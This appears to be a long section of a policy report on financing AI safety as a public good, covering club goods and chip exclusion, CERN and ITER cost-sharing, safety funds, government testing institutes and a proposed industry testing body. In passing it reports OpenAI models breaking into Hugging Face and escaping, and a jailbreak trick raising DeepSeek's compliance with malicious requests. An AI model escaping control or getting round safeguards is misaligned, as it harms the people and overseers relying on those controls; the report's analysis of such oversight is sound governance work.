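A central body could try to reward countries for joining by sharing its safety research, test results and safeguards only with members, which would turn these from public goods into club goods. But withholding a safeguard from an outsider may make members less safe too, because an accident or a stolen model in one country can harm all the others. The Montreal Protocol's members did not face this problem when they refused to buy an outsider's refrigerators, because the refusal did not damage the ozone layer.

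Suppose two members each have a 2% yearly risk of a catastrophic failure, and an outsider has a 10% risk. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 13.6%. If the members shared their methods with the outsider, its risk would fall to 4% and the overall risk to 7.8%. Suppose membership would lower the outsider's risk further, to 1%, because it would also accept inspections and help pay for better methods. The overall risk would then fall to 4.9%.

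Withholding the methods results in a risk of 4.9% if the outsider joins and 13.6% if it doesn't, while sharing them results in a certain 7.8%. Withholding therefore reduces the expected risk only if it persuades the outsider to join more than two times out of three. That is a high success rate to expect from a threat against a government that may not value the methods much. A developer that took safety seriously enough to want them badly would already be less dangerous.

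The threat also lacks credibility, because once the outsider refuses to join, the members can still cut their own risk from 13.6% to 7.8% by sharing the methods anyway. An outsider that understands this can refuse and wait, just as a small NATO ally could count on the United States to keep defending it.

Some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, stay mostly within one country. Members could withhold a safeguard against these harms from a non-member country at little risk to themselves, but this would hurt that country's citizens, who usually have no say in whether their government joins.

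### Sharing findings and withholding chips

A body can avoid much of this problem by publishing its safety findings and instead withholding chips or frontier models from outsiders. An outsider with fewer chips is less able to build a dangerous model, so exclusion may even reduce the risk to members. Two recent declarations come close to this combination by accident. On 9 November 2026, six days before the San Francisco signing, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It commits them to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can use.

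Japan and the United Kingdom signed both declarations. Together, the two texts provide for sharing some safety findings with everyone and for protecting chips and other sensitive technology. But they don't link the sharing to the protection, so a country can read everything in the repository, add nothing to it and still buy chips. The United States, which has the most influence over chip exports, did not sign in Paris. To reduce free-riding, the chip-exporting states would have to make access to chips depend on contributions to the repository or another shared resource.

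Some safety methods also improve the product, as constitutional AI did for DeepSeek, so publishing them gives outsiders part of what the central body hopes to withhold. Tests and incident reports are easier to share because they usually reveal less about how to build a stronger model.

Withholding chips can hurt safety too. Researchers in excluded countries need computing power to test large models, and an outsider with a limited supply may cut safety experiments before product development. Withholding models does similar harm, since the models best at finding software flaws also help defenders fix them. A central body could reduce both problems by giving outside safety researchers supervised access to chips and models that stay in member countries.

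For exclusion to work as an incentive, outsiders must also be able to end it by changing their behaviour. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals (The National, 2026). This showed how quickly a government can withdraw a model. But the rule depended on nationality, so it applied equally to people from countries that had joined Pax Silica, paid for safety research or done neither. It may have kept the models from people who would misuse them, but it gave no country a reason to contribute.

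### How falling costs weaken exclusion

Chip restrictions become less effective each year as outsiders become able to do more with the chips they have. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if exclusion made computing ten times as expensive for an outsider, the outsider could get today's capabilities for what members pay today after about 11 months.

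Epoch's figure measures the cost of using models, and the cost of training them may fall more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. At that rate, the same tenfold disadvantage would last about 25 months. These delays could also be longer if members kept their best models and methods to themselves, since much of the fall in cost comes from better software. But open-weight models already limit how long members could keep such a lead.

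Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on more efficient training and better chips. Without these restrictions, they say, inspectors would have to lower the size threshold for monitoring clusters by two-thirds each year to maintain the same level of control. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter. A body that relied on chip exclusion would therefore have to choose between increasingly intrusive inspections and restricting research that many of its members want.

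Falling costs weaken exclusion less as an incentive to join than as a way to contain a dangerous capability. A government that wants the newest models still falls behind if it can't buy chips, because the frontier keeps moving. But a government that only wants a competent system for its hospitals or tax offices will soon be able to run one on hardware it already owns, so access to chips will give it much less reason to join.

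## Paying for safety research together

A joint research body can attract members without threats by offering them something none of them could afford alone. AI proposals usually use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as the model. Its member states have paid for it since 1954, although anyone can read its findings.

### Why states keep paying for CERN

After the Second World War, European physicists were leaving for the United States, and no Western European country could easily afford accelerators to match the American ones. The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a joint European laboratory in 1949, and in 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, to support the idea. Governments then committed in steps. Eleven agreed to a provisional council in 1952, which chose the site and began planning, and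 twelve signed the full convention in 1953.

Under the convention, members share the cost according to their national income, averaged over three years. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of a budget of more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The same shares apply to additions. If the members agree to a 100-million-franc upgrade, Germany pays about 20 million, so it gains whenever the upgrade is worth more than that to Germany. NATO members also each paid only a share of the cost of additions to their common infrastructure.

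CERN's staff build and run the accelerators, while universities and institutes elsewhere employ most of the physicists who design the detectors and analyse the data. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN seems easy to free-ride on because its results are open. Suppose a small member pays 20 million francs a year. If it left, CERN would do 20 million francs less research, and the lost results might be worth 1 million to that country, which could still read everything else. Staying therefore makes sense only if membership gives the country more than 19 million francs' worth of benefits that outsiders don't get.

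Members do get such benefits. They vote on what to build, their citizens have better access to jobs and training, and CERN's purchasing rules favour their companies. Even so, Austria's science minister announced in 2009 that the country would leave CERN and spend its fee, about €20 million a year, on other projects. Austrian physicists protested, and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks.

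CERN can also deny access to its machines. The United States is not a member, but in 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, and its detectors, because American physicists wanted to work there. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. Hundreds of researchers at Russian institutes lost their access, though they can still read the papers. CERN therefore produces a public good but pays for it largely by offering club goods.

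### Paying in parts

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. The members contribute most of this as components instead of cash. Because contributions in kind are otherwise easy to inflate, ITER assigns each component a value in advance, and a member whose factory overspends gets no extra credit.

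Governments like this arrangement because they can spend the money at home, on companies that learn to make parts for a possible future industry. But it makes the reactor harder to build. South Korea and Europe, for example, each make sections of the same steel vacuum vessel. In 2022 ITER reported that the edges of some delivered sections were too irregular to weld as planned, and the repairs delayed assembly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project is nine years behind schedule.

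ITER's reactor can't run with a part missing, so its timetable depends on its slowest supplier. Having members contribute parts made the project closer to a weakest-effort problem, when it could have been a sum of contributions. The arrangement may also have kept the partnership together, including Russia throughout the war in Ukraine, because a member that makes a unique part is hard to expel.

An AI body would probably have to accept some contributions in kind, because developers own chips and unreleased models that it could not readily buy, whatever its budget. It would be sensible to credit these contributions at fixed values, as ITER does. Cash would be simpler for researchers' salaries and ordinary equipment.

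### A European CERN for AI

The most detailed European proposal is *Building CERN for AI*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published in early 2025. The plan would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, several times what CERN's members pay. About €25 billion of this would go to data centres, leaving €5 billion to €10 billion for salaries, grants and everything else.

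CFG expects most of the money to come from the EU, national governments and companies that commit it at the start. Companies could also fund particular programmes, buy licences to the laboratory's models or rent its spare computing power. CFG gives no formula for dividing the cost, but says full members should pay substantially more than partial ones. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive projects. The founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU states.

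Programme directors would run much of the research through universities and companies, while separate in-house teams would do work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. Each director would have three months to refine a proposal, and the programmes would last five to seven years. National representatives would decide strategy but leave daily decisions to the laboratory's leaders. CFG wants to prevent governments from steering grants to their own industries. Such steering would turn a contribution to a shared resource into a subsidy for domestic companies.

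Access to the results would depend on how dangerous they were. The laboratory would at first publish its models for anyone to use. If a model posed too great a risk, only qualified companies would get its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in exchange for funding research programmes. The laboratory would keep the riskiest models on its own computers and let customers use them remotely. CERN has never needed these levels of access because its convention requires it to publish its results.

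The equipment also wouldn't last as long as CERN's. The Large Hadron Collider started in 2008 and is still running after repeated upgrades. CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so members would have to start replacing the chips soon after the first three-year budget ran out. CFG therefore recommends long commitments like CERN's, whose members promise at least seven years of funding. A prospective member that expected the others to drop out after the first round would have good reason not to join.

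It is unclear how much safety research this would fund. CFG puts research into reliability and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) first among the laboratory's four tasks. The others are building advanced systems, applying them to social problems and developing hardware. The laboratory would also have to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from its first day. Members could therefore spend the full €35 billion on a laboratory that mainly builds models and adds little to the supply of shared safety research. Reserving part of the budget and computing time for publishable safety work would address this, but it would leave less for the commercial aims that make the project attractive to governments.

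### The funds that already exist

Existing joint funds for AI safety are about a thousand times smaller. The largest of those described here is the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing and research body, launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners had brought the total to £27 million by the time the project announced its first grants, the institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

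OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, or about a fifth. The other funders include the Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and several philanthropies. Contributions are voluntary and no formula applies. Some are in kind, as at ITER. Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division agreed to supply computing. DIGIT valued the cloud credits at up to £5 million. A credit for computing that would otherwise stand idle costs the provider much less than its listed price, so adding credits to cash overstates what the provider gave up.

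Sixty teams each received between £50,000 and £1 million. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language that people can inspect. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which may make a model's final properties easier to predict. A group of economists is applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems. These projects are too recent to judge by their findings.

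The Institute received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and funded about 7% of them. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but the Institute could fund only 60 of the 101 it shortlisted, so more money would probably have paid for more research.

The Institute said in its announcement that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. But its later page for *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't easily build a team around money that may not come again, and nothing obliges the Project's funders to pay for another round.

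The leading developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its published *Membership* conditions have required companies to support it financially for at least three years. The Forum's revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). That averages $500,000 per member.

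The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool that started in late 2023 with money from four developers and four philanthropic donors. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. That leaves at most $2.8 million before running costs, which the Forum plans to use for narrow projects on urgent problems.

The funders of the two pools overlap, but not completely:

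| Developer | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Amazon | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |

Meta's absence from both lists does not prove that it is free-riding, since it pays the Forum's fees and a company can also contribute by publishing its own research. But all six companies can use what the grantees publish, and the table shows that a voluntary fund puts little pressure on a large company that chooses not to give.

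The AI Safety Fund has already funded at least one widely useful test. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, used a grant to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that safety teams, regulators and academics can all use. A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, has written roughly 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could help with bacterial weapons, and planned to release them only after a review of the dangers. This is a good return on a few million dollars, since every developer that uses a shared test saves the cost of writing its own.

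These amounts are tiny next to the industry's other spending. CFG cites Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. At that rate, Microsoft would spend the equivalent of the entire AI Safety Fund every 80 minutes and of the Alignment Project about every four hours. Because data centres and research grants are different things, a better comparison would be with each developer's own safety budget. A company that spends heavily on internal safety research and publishes the results may contribute far more than its share of these funds suggests.

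A single philanthropic donor has given one organisation about as much as the Alignment Project's whole coalition raised. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan also reports that the next wave of philanthropic funding depends on AI companies going public. Safety research that relies on such gifts will have the most money when the industry is doing well, which may not be when it most needs the research.

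### Why pooling is harder than in physics

Unlike a new measurement of the Higgs boson, safety research often gives companies a better product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers use it to make models less harmful, but it also makes them much more useful, and so more profitable.

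Fudenberg and Koh's racing model, in which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits, helps show why competition discourages sharing. Suppose a finding would add 3 to a developer's profits if it kept the finding secret. If its rival used the finding too, the developer would lose 2 to competition but gain 1.5 because a safer rival is less likely to cause a disaster that harms them both. Sharing would leave the developer with 2.5 instead of 3, so it keeps the finding secret.

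If the effect on capabilities is half as large, secrecy is worth 1.5, and sharing is worth 0.5 plus the same safety gain of 1.5, or 2 in total, so the developer shares. A joint body can therefore expect more help with research that has small commercial side effects, such as methods for detecting deception, than with research that makes models follow instructions better. It would have to pay for the latter research or require developers to share it.

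Companies also own much of the evidence. Physicists at CERN study particle collisions in a machine that belongs to the members, but some of the most informative AI safety failures happen in models that outsiders have never seen. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research prototype. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous system, but it meant that even a joint laboratory with unlimited money would have needed OpenAI's permission to repeat the experiment.

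Redwood's investigation shows that developers do sometimes let outsiders examine such cases. Developers have also begun to share some evidence with one another, under a voluntary agreement that all of the Forum's members signed in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members might warn each other about a new way around a model's safeguards, or about a group trying to steal models. The channel is private, so this information is a club good. Developers outside the Forum don't automatically get the warnings, even though an attacker can use the same method on them.

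Full publication would be no better in such cases, because it would also inform the attacker. The Forum has proposed three levels for the results of biological tests: public, shared with trusted experts, and kept within the company. Its director, Meserole (2026), argued in June testimony that trusted channels are needed to carry information about AI risks from companies to the public and policymakers. A central body could decide which level each result belongs in. At present, the company that holds a result also judges whether it is too dangerous to release, and the company has commercial reasons to be cautious.

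### What rivals could share

Governments that regard each other as military rivals have further reasons to hold back. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, or reveal secrets about other technologies, and the rival could use its access to do harm. They then assess four areas of research against these risks.

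| Area | What it involves | Main dangers of sharing | How suitable for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims, such as how much computing a training run used | A hidden backdoor that lets a rival fake compliance; inspectors learning about hardware and security | More suitable |
| Protocols | Agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident | States promoting standards that favour their own companies | More suitable |
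| Infrastructure | Shared computing and software | A partner using it to build stronger models, or tampering with it | Less suitable |
| Evaluations | Methods for measuring what models can do | Techniques that draw out a model's full abilities; secrets about weapons or cyber defences | Less suitable |

Verification looks well suited to joint research because it mostly confirms what one side has already claimed. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance roughly what the others could learn. Inspectors could likewise confirm the size of an AI training run without seeing the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them, to reduce the danger of backdoors.

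Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A rival that joined a testing project could copy such techniques. The risk is much lower for tests of bias or false statements, so rivals can still work on those together.

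Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. No fund or levy was necessary, because the United States was itself safer if Soviet weapons couldn't go off by accident. Some AI safeguards may be similar, such as a reliable way to stop a system from copying itself.

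American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. Since 2017, American safety researchers' foreign co-authors have most often come from China, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues look only at technical risks, and they don't estimate how much each kind of cooperation would achieve. They rank the kinds of cooperation by how little rivals have to fear from them, and the least risky kinds are not always those where research would do the most good.

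### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

Some advocates of binding limits on AI would rather governments stopped discussing joint laboratories. They point out that people use "CERN for AI" for very different projects. One is a merger of all the leading developers and a pause in their race. This would help with safety, but the companies are very unlikely to agree. A second is a new public laboratory that builds its own models. Governments might well fund it, but it would probably trail the leaders by two or three generations of models and add one more competitor. A third is a centre for safety research, which could publish excellent methods but could not make any company use them.

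On this view, enforcement and political will are scarcer than research, so governments should agree on red lines (things no developer may do) and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments have settled the politics first in other cases. States signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol set limits, and the EU passed its AI Act before anyone had defined every technical threshold.

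The argument is persuasive against a laboratory whose main purpose is to catch up. Most of the money in CFG's plan would go to data centres, CFG expects commercial returns, and nothing in the plan would restrain American or Chinese developers. Casper and colleagues' evidence that adoption is already a bottleneck also supports the argument.

But governments can't enforce a red line if they can't tell whether someone has crossed it. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying how companies use AI chips as "nascent", and such methods would have to withstand tampering by the parties they monitor. Doubts about verification have held up arms control before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet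 explosions accurately. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured a test on the other's territory. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty.

That case supports both sides to some extent. The political agreement came first and gave the scientists a limit to verify, but bringing it into force took joint technical work. Starting the research while diplomats negotiate would avoid some of the delay and would not need €25 billion of data centres.

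Restraining AI also leaves other technical problems to solve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a large effort to restrain AI but opposes giving up technical safety work to pursue it. A slowdown is useful mainly because it gives people time to make systems safer, and somebody has to do and fund that work.

### Pacing the Frontier

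Many people inside the companies agree that the tools are missing. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, who reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google that evening. Willison (2026) reports a total of 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

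The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, which gives companies another reason to want the government involved.

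Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, thought the statement understated the danger. He doubted that security measures or better oversight would help much against machines that could improve themselves. His criticism applies less to tools for verifying a halt, which would be useful even to people who think no safeguard would work.

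Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. That fits the decision to slow down, because a company that did so alone could lose its lead, but it fits the development of verification tools less well. A company that paid for the tools would spend some money but lose very little ground to its competitors, since the tools would not make anybody's model stronger. The problem in funding them is ordinary free-riding, which is much easier to fix.

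The statement proposed no budget and no way to divide the cost. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government but did not name a sum. The companies could start with a fund in which each paid a fixed share of every addition to the fund, as CERN's members do, and promised several years of payments at the outset. The government could refund part of each company's contribution. In the four-developer example, a refund increased total funding, but a small levy did not. Including China would require a separate arrangement in which each side paid its own researchers and both tested the same tools, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988.

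## Shared testing of frontier models

Methods for verifying a slowdown are still at an early stage, but governments have been testing frontier models since 2023. Three leading developers now want a testing body of their own.

### What a testing body needs and produces

A testing body needs staff, secure facilities, test suites and access to models. It can produce software tools, findings and certificates. Others can free-ride on each of these inputs and outputs.

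| | How others can free-ride |
|---|---|
| Access to models | A developer withholds its own models but benefits from the public trust that tests of other models create |
| Staff | A developer hires evaluators whom a public institute trained |
| Secure facilities | A government builds none and asks an ally for results |
| Test suites | A developer uses the tests, or trains on them, without paying |
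| Software tools | Anyone downloads them |
| Published findings | Customers, competitors and other governments read them |
| Certificates | A careless holder benefits from a reputation that careful holders built |

Access to models matters most, because money can't replace it. Testers want a model weeks before its release, and preferably also a version without refusals, to see what somebody could do after getting past them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A developer that dislikes the findings can therefore refuse access to its next release.

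After access, the scarcest resource is people who can run scientifically valid tests of frontier models, and most of them work for AI companies. A public institute that trains such people loses some of them to developers that pay far more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre because such centres, unlike ordinary government offices, can compete with industry for staff.

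Certificates are the easiest product to charge for, because the body can refuse to issue one. But if a certified model causes a disaster, customers will trust the other certificates less, so a holder that does just enough to pass risks damaging a reputation it shares with its competitors.

### The British institute and its free software

The UK AI Security Institute, which also runs the Alignment Project, is the best-funded of the government testers described here. It has reported funding of £66 million a year, or about £1 per UK resident. Developers voluntarily give it early access to their models and don't pay for the tests, although they learn about flaws in their products from the results.

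Its most widely shared product is Inspect, a software framework for running tests, which it released for free in May 2024. Each test combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them and which tools it can use, and a scorer that grades the results. Inspect can run a model's code in an isolated environment, and it records each step for later review. A separate library contains more than 100 ready-made tests, many of which outsiders contributed.

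Inspect is about as pure a public good as software can be. Anyone may copy and change it, and an extra user costs the institute almost nothing. Extra users also help, because results from different testers are easier to compare when they all use the same software. Some users contribute to it too. A company that fixes a bug for its own use has a reason to submit the fix, since it would otherwise have to reapply it after every update.

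Inspect has crowded out some private work, with good results. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, had built its own testing platform, Vivaria. In 2024 it began winding down work on new Vivaria features in favour of Inspect. Crowding out was a loss in the four-developer example because the total amount of research stayed the same. Here it helped, because one good framework is more useful than two adequate ones and METR's engineers could move to work that nobody else was doing.

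Findings are harder to share fully. In May 2024 the institute published test results for five models but identified them only by colours. Researchers could learn what leading models were able to do, but a hospital choosing between two of them could not tell which results belonged to which model. Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to allow access, but it removes the pressure that a bad result would put on the company responsible.

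Britain pays for so much that others can use because it gets early knowledge of dangerous capabilities, influence over testing methods and a reputation that attracts staff. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London. These private benefits resemble those of the largest contributor in a privileged group, and relying on them has the same weakness. A British government that valued them less could cut the institute's budget, and foreign users of Inspect would have no obligation to fund it.

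### The international network

Government institutes also test models together. In November 2024, Britain, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia founded an international network, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Each member pays for its own work, and none owes a fixed share of a common budget.

In the first joint exercise, institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether they would get the same results. Small differences in method affected the results. In the next exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, to see whether safeguards worked as well as they did in English. The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

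Language testing is well suited to this arrangement. Kenyan evaluators can judge answers in Swahili more cheaply than British ones could, and Kenya has an obvious interest in the results. If a member leaves the work to others, its language may go untested. Free-riding is easier on tests for biological or cyber risks, because a flaw that Britain finds usually threatens Kenya too.

The models in the first two exercises had weights that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission to test them. They do need permission to test unreleased models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. The other members could read the reports, but each would have had to negotiate its own access to repeat the tests. Apart from the EU, which can now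 demand access under the AI Act, members still depend on what developers choose to show them.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed that the institutes keep separate standards efforts consistent with one another. They can do this only if they can read and trust each other's results, and the American member has recently made that harder.

### The American centre

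The US government's testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026, when President Donald Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US centre has good access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes similar agreements with three more companies in 2026. But it gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. At a full cost of $250,000 a person, that would pay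 for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The June 2026 House draft would give the centre ten times as much a year.

The United States looks like a free-rider on Britain if only budgets are compared, though that comparison is not quite fair because American intelligence agencies also test models and don't publish what they spend. The developers also benefit from the centre's work without funding it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which is reasonable, but it means asking taxpayers to pay for something OpenAI uses.

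The centre has had trouble keeping a director. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then, Arvind Raman has run the centre alongside his main job as head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

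It also stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Any company choosing a model had been able to use those reports for free. In September 2025, for instance, the centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Publication also let readers examine the methods, which was useful because some might suspect an American agency of wanting a Chinese model to do badly.

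The Associated Press, citing two former government officials who asked for anonymity, also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a compatible account in October from the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. According to that account, three senior staff would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

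Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither report contains evidence that anybody has changed a result. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if somebody had, so the reporting line and the lack of publication are more worrying together than separately.

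### Why secret results are not a public good

The secrecy goes beyond one small agency. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers take part voluntarily (Newsday, 2026). The order also calls for classified tests of cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The government then helps choose which "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, get early access, but it has published no criteria for choosing them.

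Classifying a test result turns it from a public good into a club good, because the government then decides who may read it. Those readers are a few agencies, the developer and perhaps some trusted partners.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and its result is worth $300,000 to each of ten governments. If one government runs the test and publishes the result, the result is worth $3 million to the ten combined. Keeping it secret would prevent free-riding, but only $300,000 of that value would remain, because the other nine governments would not benefit. They could run the test themselves, but none would pay $1 million for a result worth $300,000 to it.

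Testing still provides some of the benefit when the results are confidential. If a test reveals a flaw and the developer fixes it, every user of that model is safer. But other developers' models may have the same flaw, and those developers may never hear about it. A developer that declines to fix the flaw also faces no pressure from customers, because they don't know about it.

Testers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed account of how a model found a way into a power company's network would help attackers, and published test questions can leak into training data. Neither reason requires keeping everything secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST already runs a programme that tests models on blind datasets. Developers don't see the questions in these datasets, but the tester can still publish the scores.

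Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the levels fixed from the start because officials tend to classify more and more without defined limits. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Publishing it would be a modest first step, since outsiders could judge the rules even if they could not see the results.

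The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and work for the defence department, assess the standards before the agencies make a final decision. These centres depend on the government rather than developers for money, so they are better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

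Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Preventing theft is a weakest-effort problem, because a thief needs only one poorly protected copy, so giving copies of models to a badly protected tester would undo some of the developers' own security. Testers can limit this risk by working remotely on models that stay on the developer's computers, but they then have to trust the developer to give them access to the right model.

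### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American testing body that the industry would mostly pay for. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US securities brokers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that the body would need substantial funding for top technical staff and a lot of computing power.

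The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. Their developers would submit them for review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, wherever it came from. The body would first develop tests with the companies, and later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train on them. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. If necessary, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

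For a large developer, the fee would probably be the smaller part of the cost. If membership cost $20 million a year and a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a full 30-day delay would cost $300 million. The actual delay should be shorter, because a company can prepare for a launch while the tests run. But a developer that stayed out of a voluntary scheme would avoid both the fee and the delay, and would still benefit if the scheme made the public less afraid of AI.

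Hassabis would address this through the later compulsory stage. Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts a voluntary start on practical grounds but wants a precise plan for the move to the compulsory stage. Amodei would skip the voluntary stage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his preferred body to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a government agency that could block releases from its first day.

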